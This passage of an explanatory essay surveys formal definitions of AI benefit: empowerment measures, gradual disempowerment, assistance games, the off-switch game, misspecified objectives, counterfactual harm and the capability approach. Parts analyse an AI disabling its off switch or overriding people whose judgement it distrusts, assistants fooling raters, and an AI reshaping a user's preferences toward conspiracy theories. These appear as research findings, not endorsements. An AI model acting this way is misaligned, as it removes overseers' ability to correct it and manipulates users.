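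But the protection weakens quickly as more people stand to gain. With four beneficiaries instead of three, the sum starts at 1.25. The AI can then raise P by taking one person's last bit if each of the four ends up with more than two bits, so the protection is hardly a right. To protect one person's last bit against gains to everybody else alive, ξ would have to be about 33.

The formula protects people much better when the beneficiaries already have plenty of power. If the beneficiaries started with 5 bits each, or 32 options, giving 768 of them unlimited power would still not justify taking another person's last bit.

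It can also justify taking a great deal from the powerful. Suppose one person has 1,024 options and another has two. With ξ at 2 and only present power counted, reducing the first person to four options would be worthwhile if it gave the second the equivalent of half an option more. Many people who favour redistribution would find this exchange absurd. A smaller ξ would make it less attractive, but would also protect the powerless less.

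Anonymity is easier to defend for a government than for a personal assistant. It prevents the AI from favouring the rich or its own developer, but it also gives the user no priority over a stranger. P also doesn't depend on how people got their power. If an AI took one person's savings and gave them to somebody who had exactly as little as the first person was left with, the two would swap positions and P would stay the same. Promises, ownership and consent affect P only when violating them changes what people can do later.

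Heitzig and Potham mention a compromise in which an AI assists its current user as long as it does not expect aggregate human power to fall in the long run. This restores the user's priority but still allows the AI to harm a bystander if other people gain enough power to keep the aggregate from falling.

### Who counts

The sum covers a fixed list of people, which someone has to draw up. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that large-scale uses would raise the question of who counts as human, as well as the problems of population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people.

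Those problems would appear as soon as the list could change. Each extra person adds to the sum unless their power is infinite, so P falls. Two people with one bit each have a P of 1 when ξ is 2. If a third person with one bit joins them, P drops to about 0.42, although nobody has lost any power. An AI that maximised P would therefore have a reason to discourage births. If it removed the dead from the list, P would also rise after a death.

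Keeping the dead on the list with zero bits would remove the reward for deaths, but not the penalty for births. Dividing the sum by the number of people would stop penalising a birth that leaves everybody with the same power. But then the death of somebody with below-average power would raise the score if the AI took them off the list. No choice of ξ settles how the AI should treat changes in the population.

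### When the goal is power over somebody else

Some people want to control others, and a measure that counts all possible goals equally rates them as more empowered if they can. Heitzig and Potham say they did not investigate how people can influence one another's power. They expect that their AI would be even less willing to give someone the means to harm others than the means to harm themselves, because it is averse to inequality.

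A small example supports them. Suppose a user and a neighbour each have three options that are certain to succeed, and the AI could give the user a fourth by handing over a key to lock the neighbour up. The AI does not know what the user wants, so it expects them to use the key a quarter of the time. Each of the neighbour's options would then have a 75% chance of success. With ζ and ξ both at 2, the sum would rise from 0.22 to 0.41, so P would fall and the AI keeps the key.

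The result depends on the neighbour having some power to lose, since individual power cannot fall below zero bits. If a prisoner has no power and no prospect of regaining any, giving the guard ten new ways to mistreat them would raise the guard's power without lowering the prisoner's. P would rise, so this would count as an improvement, though freeing the prisoner would probably raise P more.

Designers could give no credit for goals that consist of dominating somebody, much as Turner left torture out of his set of goals. They would then have to judge which goals are acceptable, and many ordinary roles, such as parent, employer and police officer, involve some power over other people.

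### Many assistants, each serving its own user

Harm to others can also build up from many small effects. As a made-up example, suppose 100 people each have a 60% chance of reaching their goals. An assistant raises its user's chance by 5 percentage points and lowers everybody else's by 0.1 points. Whatever the others do, each person does better with an assistant than without one. But if all 100 people use one, each gains 5 points from their own assistant and loses 9.9 points because of the other 99 assistants, so everybody's chance falls to 55.1%.

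Every assistant in this example passes the 98% test for every person, because none lowers anybody's chance by more than a small fraction. Turner had conceded that AIs that are each non-obstructive could together have a bad effect. An assistant that counted everybody's gains and losses would refuse to act, because acting would do more harm than good. Its user would then have a reason to switch to an assistant that served only that user.

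Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that something like this could happen to humanity as a whole, without any AI seizing power. They point out that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and cooperation to function. About 60% of US economic output goes to paying for labour. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content.

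If AI systems do most of the work, this dependence weakens. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens. Companies that insist on human oversight may lose business to those that don't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. The remedies can create new problems too. A state that supports people who have lost their wages gains power over them at the same time as it stops needing their taxes.

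In the milder scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people become richer but have less and less influence over what the economy produces and how governments act. In the more extreme one, people struggle to get enough land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them. Either could happen even if each AI follows its instructions. They conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, but do not claim to have a concrete plan that would be sufficient.

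### Would people let this happen?

The argument relies on a long chain of social predictions, and critics have questioned several of them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse. He argues that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of losing influence could therefore provoke political resistance long before AI systems had replaced most workers.

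This is a good reason not to treat the decline as inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Neither side can say how strong the resistance would be. Resistance also wouldn't guarantee a good outcome, since Jedlička himself expects it could lead to serious conflict.

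Another possible answer, which Kulveit and colleagues include among their proposals, is to give everybody an AI representative that argues for their interests. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* accepts that this would help somewhat, but points out that states and corporations also pursue their own goals. If they get equally good AI, people may be no better able to resist them than before. In the made-up example, better representatives would not help if each one just won more for its own user at other users' expense. They would have to negotiate limits that all 100 people could rely on.

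*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, because people can be selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI might handle difficult problems better and increase people's effective control. The essay also suggests that people could deal with problems as they emerge, and guesses that gradual disempowerment is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

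Whether delegation reduces somebody's power depends partly on the measure. If an AI reliably does what a person asks, they can reach more goals than before, and their instructions strongly affect what happens. If the AI acts well without consulting them, they may be just as satisfied, but their actions no longer carry any information about the result. They would also find it harder to change course if the AI began making mistakes, which is why Kulveit and colleagues worry about a loss of influence even if people remain prosperous.

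## Benefit judged by what a person actually wants

An AI can protect or widen a person's options without bringing them any closer to what they want, as the general helper does for someone who wants C. A designer who wants active benefit can instead require an improvement for the goal the person actually has. If that goal is P*, the condition is

V_P*(on | π) > V_P*(off | π)

This is Turner's impact alignment applied to one goal. Designers could also ask the AI to maximize the left-hand side. But they can't write P* into the AI, so it has to act on its best estimate of what the person wants.

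Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued for building AI this way. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), he calls a machine beneficial to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve people's objectives rather than its own. He suggests three principles for building "provably beneficial" machines: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from human behaviour.

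### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a mathematical model, which most researchers now call an assistance game. A person and an AI act in the same world and share one reward function, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the person's and the AI's actions, and θ stands for what the person wants. Only the person knows θ.

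The AI starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each possible θ. It sees the state of the world and what the person does, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | a_H) ∝ P(θ) × P(a_H | θ)

An action makes it more probable that a person has a particular goal if someone with that goal would be likely to take it. The term P(a_H | θ) is a human policy function, so an assistance game needs one too.

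In an example from the paper, a person needs paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3 and one of each otherwise. If the robot sees two staples, it concludes that θ lies between 0 and 1/3, with an average of 1/6. Making 90 staples is then worth 90 × 5/6 = 75 on average, compared with 50 for the mixed batch, so the robot makes staples.

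A person who understands the robot can do better by teaching it. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so somebody working alone would make two staples. But the robot would respond by making 90 more staples, worth 45.9, whereas seeing one of each would have led it to make a mixed batch worth 50. The person should therefore give up 0.02 now to avoid losing 4.1 later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same effect in simulations of a robot learning to navigate a grid. The robot behaved better after demonstrations designed to teach it than after demonstrations that only maximised the demonstrator's reward.

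### Acting on a guess

Suppose an AI must act as one of the assistants in the running example. The trade-off assistant would be at least as good as the others on average however likely C was, so leave it out. The AI gives C a probability of c and divides the rest equally between A and B. The person's expected chance of success is then

- 0.6 − 0.4c with the idle assistant,
- 0.7 − 0.5c with the general helper,
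- 0.1 + 0.85c with the single-goal assistant.

The single-goal assistant overtakes the general helper when 1.35c is greater than 0.6, which means when c is above 4/9.

| Probability of C | Idle assistant | General helper | Single-goal assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| 4/9 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.87 |

An AI that begins with equal probabilities will switch after a single action that is more than 1.6 times as likely from someone who wants C as from someone who wants A or B. If the person in fact wants A, their chance of success then falls from 0.6 to 0.1. An AI that aims at benefit has to accept this risk, because the expected gain for people who want C outweighs the expected loss for everyone else when the probability that the person wants C is 0.6.

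The AI can often avoid the choice by asking what the person wants. If c is 0.5 and the person answers truthfully, the AI can act as the single-goal assistant for people who want C and as the general helper for everyone else. This raises the expected chance of success from 0.525 to 0.825, so asking is worthwhile unless its drawbacks outweigh this gain of 0.3. An AI that was certain that the person wants C would see no value in asking.

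### Why uncertainty can make an AI defer

The same reasoning applies to letting somebody veto a plan. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that can carry out its plan immediately, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the person can let it continue or switch it off. The plan is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0.

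Suppose the robot thinks U is 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting immediately is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. A rational person who knows U would allow the plan if U is 10 and stop it if U is −20, so waiting is worth 8 on average. With such a person, waiting is never worse than the robot's other choices, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

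This result depends on the person choosing well. If they make the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, and the robot does better by acting without permission once e is above 1/3. If the robot is certain that the plan is worth 10, it will act without permission whenever there is any chance of human error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this in some cases. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery should not offer the child an off switch. The danger is that an overconfident AI might treat competent adults the same way.

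In later versions of the game, the person also sends the robot a message about their preferences. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that a robot facing a fully rational person never disables the switch, but that a robot facing a less rational person must be uncertain to leave the switch alone. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for assistance more generally and shows that, in variants of the game, the person has no reason to lie. Even an uncertain robot may still override someone whose judgement it distrusts, as the example with e shows. Carey and Everitt raise a version of this problem when they point out that assistance games can fail if the AI misjudges how people behave.

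### What "provably" covers

If doing nothing is one of the AI's options, the best policy in an assistance game must be at least as good as doing nothing, averaged over the AI's prior. Because this guarantee holds only on average, the policy could still leave the person who wants A worse off than if the AI had done nothing.

The average also depends on how accurate the prior is. Suppose the AI gives C a probability of 0.9, but only one user in ten wants C and the rest are divided equally between A and B. The AI acts as the single-goal assistant does, and the users' average chance of success falls from 0.56 to 0.185. A prior that gives some goal zero probability is worse, because no evidence can then raise that probability.

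Computation was another obstacle for a long time. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a much faster way to solve assistance games that also didn't require assuming the person is rational. But researchers still mostly worked with about ten possible goals in small grid worlds.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) moves to the building game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a player build a house without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10^400 houses. Each correct block earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1. A neural network predicts the player's next actions and the likely rewards, and the assistant uses these predictions to search for its next move.

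| | Share of house completed | Player's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated player alone | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| With a standard learning method | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| With AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27% |

The standard method failed because most early guesses about where to put a block were wrong, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero learned to act once it had enough evidence. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the player removed a single block, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

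Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with this assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. This is good evidence that an AI can benefit people while it is still working out what they want. But the test conditions were favourable. The training and test houses came from the same collection, so the assistant's prior was roughly correct, and a player's plan did not change halfway through. Laidlaw and colleagues hope the method could eventually replace reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models to produce answers that people rate highly. An assistant trained on ratings can gain by fooling the people who give them, an incentive that assistance games remove by rewarding the assistant only if the person really does better.

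### An incomplete list of values

Designers usually give an AI a fixed objective covering the things they can measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens when that objective leaves out some of what people care about. In the model, the state of the world has several attributes, and people always prefer more of each, but the AI's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so increasing one attribute eventually means reducing another.

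Their example is a system that recommends content online. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's wellbeing, and total utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, so at that limit, the higher an attribute already is, the more the others must fall to raise it further. The designers ask the system to increase only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. With made-up starting values, and assuming that no attribute can fall below zero, the result might look like this.

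| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Wellbeing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Partway through | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| At the end | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

At first the system makes people better off, because revenue and engagement were too low. It then keeps increasing them past the point that is best for people. As long as any diversity or wellbeing remains, the system can give up a little of it for slightly more revenue or engagement.

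Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that some attribute missing from the objective can fall far enough to produce a loss of that size. Every fixed, incomplete objective has this problem, and a better optimiser only reaches the bad outcome sooner.

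They also show how people could get the benefit without the loss, for example by repeatedly correcting the objective. At the start, a unit of resources adds far more utility through revenue or engagement than through wellbeing, so those are the right things to increase. When the values reach 5, the person must stop the system or change its objective. Each step is guaranteed to help if the AI doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and leaves them able to correct it. If it might be wasteful, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off at once and gain nothing. This supports Shah's suggestion that people could keep correcting a slow AI until it helped them.

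Another way is to forbid the AI to change anything outside its objective. Any gain it makes is then real, but may be small. In the example, a system that could change only revenue and engagement would achieve nothing, because the two are already in balance. Combining both methods works best. If the objective covers revenue and diversity, the system moves both to 5 and the total rises to 18. If the person then switches the objective to engagement and wellbeing, the total reaches 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under some further assumptions about the shape of utility and costs, repeatedly choosing such pairs leads to the best possible state. But an AI can hold wellbeing constant only if it can tell what affects wellbeing, which was the designers' original difficulty.

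Even an objective that leaves nothing out can go wrong if it rewards a means as though it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent that reaches its goal must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the designers also give the agent a twentieth of the goal's reward for each moment it spends in a state that helps it reach the goal, it earns more by staying in that state and never reaches the goal.

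### Separating harm from benefit

Expected utility adds gains and losses together, although many people think that harming someone is worse than failing to help them. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, separate the two by comparing what happens to a person with what would have happened to the same person under some default action:

- harm = expected value of max(0, U_default − U_actual)
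- benefit = expected value of max(0, U_actual − U_default)

The benefit minus the harm equals the overall change in expected utility.

The paper's main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, half of whom would have survived without it.

| | Chance of recovery | Benefit | Harm |
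|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

An AI that maximised expected utility would be indifferent between the treatments. Both would also satisfy Turner's inequality, because each raises the patient's chance of recovery. Richens and colleagues suggest subtracting λ times the harm from utility. With any λ above zero, the AI would prefer Treatment 1. When they applied this method to trial data on the drug aripiprazole, they found that a dose slightly below the most effective one could reduce expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the effect.

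Calculating harm requires a causal model, because nobody can observe the same patient with and without treatment. In the running example, the single-goal assistant raises the chance of reaching C from 0.2 to 0.95, but these probabilities alone don't determine the harm. If everyone who would have succeeded alone still succeeds with the assistant, the benefit is 0.75 and there is no harm. If success with the assistant is independent of success alone, the benefit is 0.76 and the harm is 0.01. Designers must also choose the default action for comparison, and this choice can change the result. For example, a drug can look beneficial compared with a placebo but harmful compared with standard care.

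Harm aversion lets designers move gradually between benefit and non-obstruction. Suppose the default is no AI and harm is as low as the probabilities allow. The single-goal assistant causes a harm of 0.5 to anyone who wants A or B, and none to someone who wants C. If λ is 0, the AI prefers the single-goal assistant to the general helper when c is above 4/9. If λ is 1, c must be above about 0.59, and if λ is 10, above about 0.88. As λ grows, the AI needs to be almost certain that the person wants C before it risks harming someone who wants A or B.

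### Goals that behaviour does not reveal

All of this assumes that an AI can learn what people want by watching them. Heitzig and Potham object that assistance games require a true utility function to exist and an AI to be able to identify it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged in their original paper on assistance games that many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. For example, someone who wants tea and always presses the wrong button on a drinks machine behaves exactly like someone who wants coffee and always presses the right one. An AI can tell them apart only by assuming something about how competent they are.

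In the grid simulations, the robot did best when it expected people to be good at pursuing their goals but to make some mistakes, because it could then learn more from small differences in behaviour about how much they cared about each thing. It did worst when it expected either random or perfect behaviour. Random behaviour carries no information about goals, and many different goals can lead to the same perfect route.

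One reply is that an AI doesn't have to identify the exact goal. The robot in the stationery example never learns θ, but it learns enough to make staples. The assistant can also ask questions, or try something small and see whether the person undoes it. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) goes further by designing assistance for people with limited reasoning, and it describes other research on assistants that only give advice and leave the person in control of the task.

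These replies are convincing for goals that people can recognise and express, such as the shape of a house, but weaker where people have no settled preference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* objects that the comparisons used to train language models usually require people to state a complete preference, even though they may find two options impossible to compare. Someone choosing between two careers might be unable to compare them, and an AI that assumed they could would treat a hesitant answer as evidence of a preference they do not have.

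### Goals that change

In the original assistance game, the person's goal, θ, never changes. If Alice asks an assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, then later asks it to ignore that instruction and order a burger, the model must treat both requests as evidence about one fixed goal. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use this example to argue that designers must decide which version of a person the AI should serve.

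They model preferences as part of the state of the world, so the AI's actions can change them. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob scores the first one at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores every later one at 100. The second step therefore cancels the initial loss, and each step after that adds 100. An AI that maximises the total reward Bob would report at each moment will convert him whenever it has more than two steps.

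Serving the preferences that Bob had at the start would prevent this, but it can also trap people in their old views. If Bob had already been a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned his preferences, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that similarly encourages unhealthy patterns of thought because its user endorsed them when training began. The mathematics can't determine which changes are acceptable, because the same numbers that describe Bob might also describe a reluctant student who comes to love music.

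Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for handling preferences that change and found that each either led to undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. One of the overly cautious objectives accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. This closely resembles non-obstruction, with a person's possible future selves in place of their possible goals, and it has the same weakness. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that inaction always passes, so the rule would probably often recommend doing nothing.

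Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people can help friends whose preferences change, even without a theory of how to do it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticises personal assistants that treat a user's current preferences as a fixed target, and reports a proposal by Kanwal and Tran that alignment should regulate how AI systems affect the development of preferences. The paper's own study is of how alignment interacts with changing norms across a population. Regulating influence seems sensible, but somebody would have to decide which influences are good for people, and a person's preferences at any one time can be a poor guide to that.

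### Weighting possible goals by learned beliefs

Heitzig and Potham propose a middle way between an assistance game and their own measure of power, which counts every possible goal equally. The AI would start without any view about what the person wants and update its beliefs as it watched them. It would then replace the sum over goals in individual power with an average weighted by those beliefs:

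I(s) = log2 Σ_g p(g) × C_g(s)^ζ

Here p(g) is the current probability that the person has goal g, and C_g(s) is again their capability for it. If p stayed equal across goals, the AI would only widen the person's options, but if the AI learned their goals quickly, it would behave more like an ordinary assistant. Designers could also make the AI gradually unlearn what it had inferred, so that it kept protecting goals the person might return to.

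This is an attractive way to handle changing goals, but it gives A and B little protection in the running example. With ζ at 2 and only present power counted, the single-goal assistant scores higher than the general helper once the probability of C passes about 0.36, compared with 4/9 for an AI that maximises the expected chance of success. The measure again favours the single-goal assistant because it rewards reliability. Starting from equal weights, the AI would switch after one action that was only about 11% more likely from someone who wanted C than from someone who wanted A or B. Slow learning would barely delay the switch, so designers who wanted to protect A and B would also need to choose a ζ close to 1 or add a separate penalty for harm.

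## Benefit judged by wellbeing or capability

Giving people what they want doesn't always benefit them. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a free, unlimited drug that brings no pleasure but leaves anyone who takes it with a strong desire for another dose every morning, and with severe suffering if they go without. An AI that got someone addicted to this drug and then supplied it would satisfy a strong desire every day without making the person's life any better.

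A different problem is that people living in deprivation may lower their expectations to cope, as the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen found. Philosophers call the resulting preferences adaptive. Suppose a woman's family never let her go to school, and all she hopes for is a better stove. An assistant that gets her the stove has achieved everything she wants, even though she still has no schooling.

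Both AIs can raise the person's chance of reaching the goals they have, so both can count as beneficial when judged by those goals. Designers who find this unacceptable can instead judge an AI by people's wellbeing, or by what people are able to do and be.

### Three accounts of wellbeing

Wellbeing is whatever is ultimately good for a person, as opposed to useful for getting something else. Roger Crisp, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, describes the three standard theories, under which wellbeing consists in pleasure, in satisfied desire or in a list of goods. Each could become a target of the form

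W(on) > W(off)

where W is a person's expected wellbeing over some period. The theories differ in what W measures, and so in how an AI could raise it without helping.

| Theory | What the AI would increase | A bad way to increase it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Pleasure minus pain | Replace the person's life with pleasant illusions |
| Desire theory | Satisfied desires | Create desires that are easy to satisfy |
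| Objective list theory | Goods such as knowledge and friendship | Force the goods on someone who doesn't want them |

The simplest kind of hedonism comes from Jeremy Bentham, who valued an experience by its intensity and duration. W is then the sum of intensity times duration, with pain counting as negative. A well-known objection compares an eighty-year human life with the life of an oyster that feels only very faint pleasure. If the human's pleasure averages 5 units and the oyster's 0.001, the oyster's total overtakes the human's after 400,000 years. Many people would still choose the human life, however long the oyster lived.

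Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that would give people any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel, without their knowing that none of it was real. He thought that plugging in would be a big mistake. Hedonists can reply that people get more pleasure from activities they believe to be valuable in themselves, so it is useful for them to distrust the machine. This reply explains the distrust, but it gives an AI that maximises pleasure no reason to avoid building the machine.

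Desire theories avoid this problem because someone who wants to write a novel has not done so by hallucinating one. But they have had to become more complicated to deal with other cases:

1. If only present desires count, an angry teenager who wants to shoot himself to spite his mother would be better off doing so. The theory therefore has to consider his whole life.
2. If every desire over a lifetime counts, Parfit's drug is good for people. Desires about the shape of one's life, such as not wanting to be an addict, therefore have to take priority.
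3. A monk who has lived in a monastery since childhood may prefer to stay because he can't imagine anything else. The theory therefore has to use the desires he would have if he were fully informed.
4. Even a fully informed mathematician might want most of all to count blades of grass. Some philosophers accept that this would then be the best life for her.

An AI using the last version would have to predict what people would want if they knew all the relevant facts. Crisp adds that, on a desire theory, people benefit only if they actually have the desire. So if the monk would want to move to a farm once he understood farming, an AI that simply moved him there would not yet have benefited him. It would have to tell him about farming first.

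According to objective list theories, some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. These theories handle the drug and stove cases most easily, because an addict may lack health and the woman lacks education, whatever they want. They are also the theories an AI could most obviously use as an excuse to overrule people.

### Whose wellbeing, when and by what measure

Suppose reaching A in the running example would raise the person's wellbeing by 10 units, while reaching C, which they want, would lower it by 5.

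| | Expected wellbeing if the person pursues C | If the person pursued A instead |
|---|---|---|
| Idle assistant | −1 | 6 |
| General helper | −1 | 7 |
| Single-goal assistant | −4.75 | 1 |
| Trade-off assistant | −4.75 | 5.9 |

The two assistants that help most with C are now the worst for the person who wants C. The table also shows that changing the person's mind would improve their wellbeing more than changing the assistant would. An honest conversation might change their mind, but so might lies, and W is the same in both cases if the person ends up equally well off.

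The designers must also choose the period over which to measure benefit. A life whose wellbeing is 2, then 4, then 6 has the same total as one whose wellbeing is 6, then 4, then 2, but some philosophers think the life that improves is better. An AI that discounts future wellbeing would give the higher score to the life that gets worse.

Wellbeing is also hard to measure. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* distinguishes several things people might mean by happiness, including tranquillity, a balance of pleasure over pain, satisfaction with one's life and a stable emotional condition. The parent of a newborn might score high on satisfaction and very low on tranquillity. A woman who is happy because she wrongly believes her husband adores her may lack wellbeing by many people's standards, but no questionnaire about her mood would reveal it.

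The choice of baseline matters most for people who start with very little. If an AI raises someone's wellbeing from 1 to 2, it passes a test that compares outcomes with the AI on and off, even if a decent life would be a 6. Designers who want to guarantee a decent life need a minimum standard as well as this comparison.

### What people are really able to do and be

The capability approach provides such a standard. Sen developed it from the 1970s, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum later gave it a more definite form. Ingrid Robeyns and Morten Byskov, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011), define a functioning as something a person does or is, such as travelling or being well nourished, and a capability as the real opportunity to achieve a functioning if one chooses to.

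A capability is a real freedom, which a legal right alone does not guarantee. A citizen with a legal right to vote has only the formal freedom to do so if she lives 200 kilometres from the polling station and has no way to get there. If she lived next door and stayed at home, she would have the capability to vote but not the functioning, which is the act of voting.

People differ in what they can do with the same money and equipment, so these are not enough to measure capability. Someone who needs a wheelchair can do less with the same income than someone who doesn't, and also has to spend part of it on the wheelchair. Happiness is not enough either. If the wheelchair user is easily pleased and the other person is hard to please, an AI that tried to make them equally happy might give most of its help to the person who needs it less.

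Empowerment counts a person's options, but capability depends much more on what those options are than on how many there are. In one example from the literature, a second, equally good brand of washing liquid adds an option but hardly matters to anybody's life unless it turns out to affect their health. The panel of 256 lamp patterns would add almost nothing for the same reason, while the choice of an effective treatment would add a great deal. Heitzig and Potham took inspiration from Sen for their measure of power, but they count every possible goal equally and so don't judge which ones matter more.

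Somebody therefore has to decide which capabilities matter. Many writers define the term neutrally, so that being able to pollute a river is also a capability, and an AI told simply to expand people's capabilities would have no reason to avoid that one. Nussbaum names ten to which she thinks everybody has a right:

- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
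- practical reason
- affiliation with other people
- relations with other species
- play
- control over one's environment

One could value each person's options by that person's own preferences. Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, propose such a method, which accounts for how much a person values having diverse options. But people's preferences can adapt to their circumstances, and Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, discusses the risk that such measures count this adaptation as an increase in freedom. If a woman who can't go to school comes to like housework, her score may rise because she now likes one of her options, even though she has gained no new ones. One suggested remedy, which Costella questions, is to use only reasonable preferences, but then somebody has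 to decide which preferences are reasonable.

### A formal test for benefit

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turn the capability approach into a mathematical account of when an AI benefits somebody. They describe a possible way of living, b, as the result of what a person has and how they use it:

b = f(x; s, c)

Here x stands for the person's resources, s for the society they live in, c for personal characteristics such as eyesight or literacy, and f for the way they use their resources. Reading novels, for example, takes books (x), literacy (c) and a library within reach (s). An AI can change people's lives through x, s or c.

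Three sets of possible lives then matter:

- Q contains every life the person could choose.
- Q\* contains the lives in Q that keep all their basic capabilities, such as Nussbaum's ten, above a minimum level. London and Heidari call this real freedom.
- M contains the best lives in Q by the person's own considered values.

London and Heidari compare lives using a function v that gives each life a separate score for each of the person's main aims. One life is better than another only if it scores at least as high on every aim and higher on at least one. Many lives therefore cannot be ranked against each other, and M usually contains several lives. They prefer this to a single number because a person may refuse to trade family against career at any rate of exchange.

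They set two conditions that an AI's effect on a person must meet to be morally permissible. Q′ and Q\*′ are the sets after the AI has acted.

1. If the person had real freedom before, some must remain, so Q\*′ must not be empty.
2. For every life b in M, there must be a life b′ in Q′ that is at least as good by the person's values, so v(b′) ≥ v(b) on every aim.

The first condition is weak because it allows an AI to remove nearly all of someone's options as long as one decent life remains. The second is much stricter and resembles non-obstruction, but considers a person's best lives instead of their possible goals. An AI may take away options the person has no use for, but it may not make any of their best lives worse.

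Neither condition requires an AI to do any good. To describe the good an AI can do, London and Heidari distinguish trivial benefits from meaningful ones. A smart speaker that plays music without a phone gives most people only a trivial benefit. An AI provides a meaningful benefit, which they also call assistance, if it improves a person's access to basic capabilities or gives them a better way to pursue the life they value. Their examples are a system that plans routes for emergency supplies after an earthquake and one that helps a small business owner build a website.

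The formulas don't always match these descriptions. Suppose someone can have a life that scores 9 for career and 2 for family, or one that scores 2 and 9. An AI makes a third life possible, with 6 for each. Many people would be delighted, but the formula doesn't count this as assistance, because the new life is not better than either of the others on both aims. The definition of assistance through real freedom also leaves out help for an earthquake victim who has fallen below the minimum, because it requires an improvement over some life already in Q\* and the victim has none. London and Heidari regard lifting people above the minimum as the most significant benefit, so they would presumably want to amend the formula.

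### Five ways to go wrong

London and Heidari use the same sets to explain how AI systems can wrong people. Usually someone other than the wronged person is responsible, such as a relative who installs the system or a company that designs it.

| Wrong | What the other party does |
|---|---|
| Unjustified paternalism | Restricts someone's choices for their own good without sufficient justification |
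| Coercion | Uses force, or threatens to make someone worse off, with no right to do so |
| Deception | Controls someone's information so that they misjudge their options |
| Exploitation | Steers someone's choices for the material gain of somebody else |
| Domination | Has enough power to get the choice it wants, whatever the person values |

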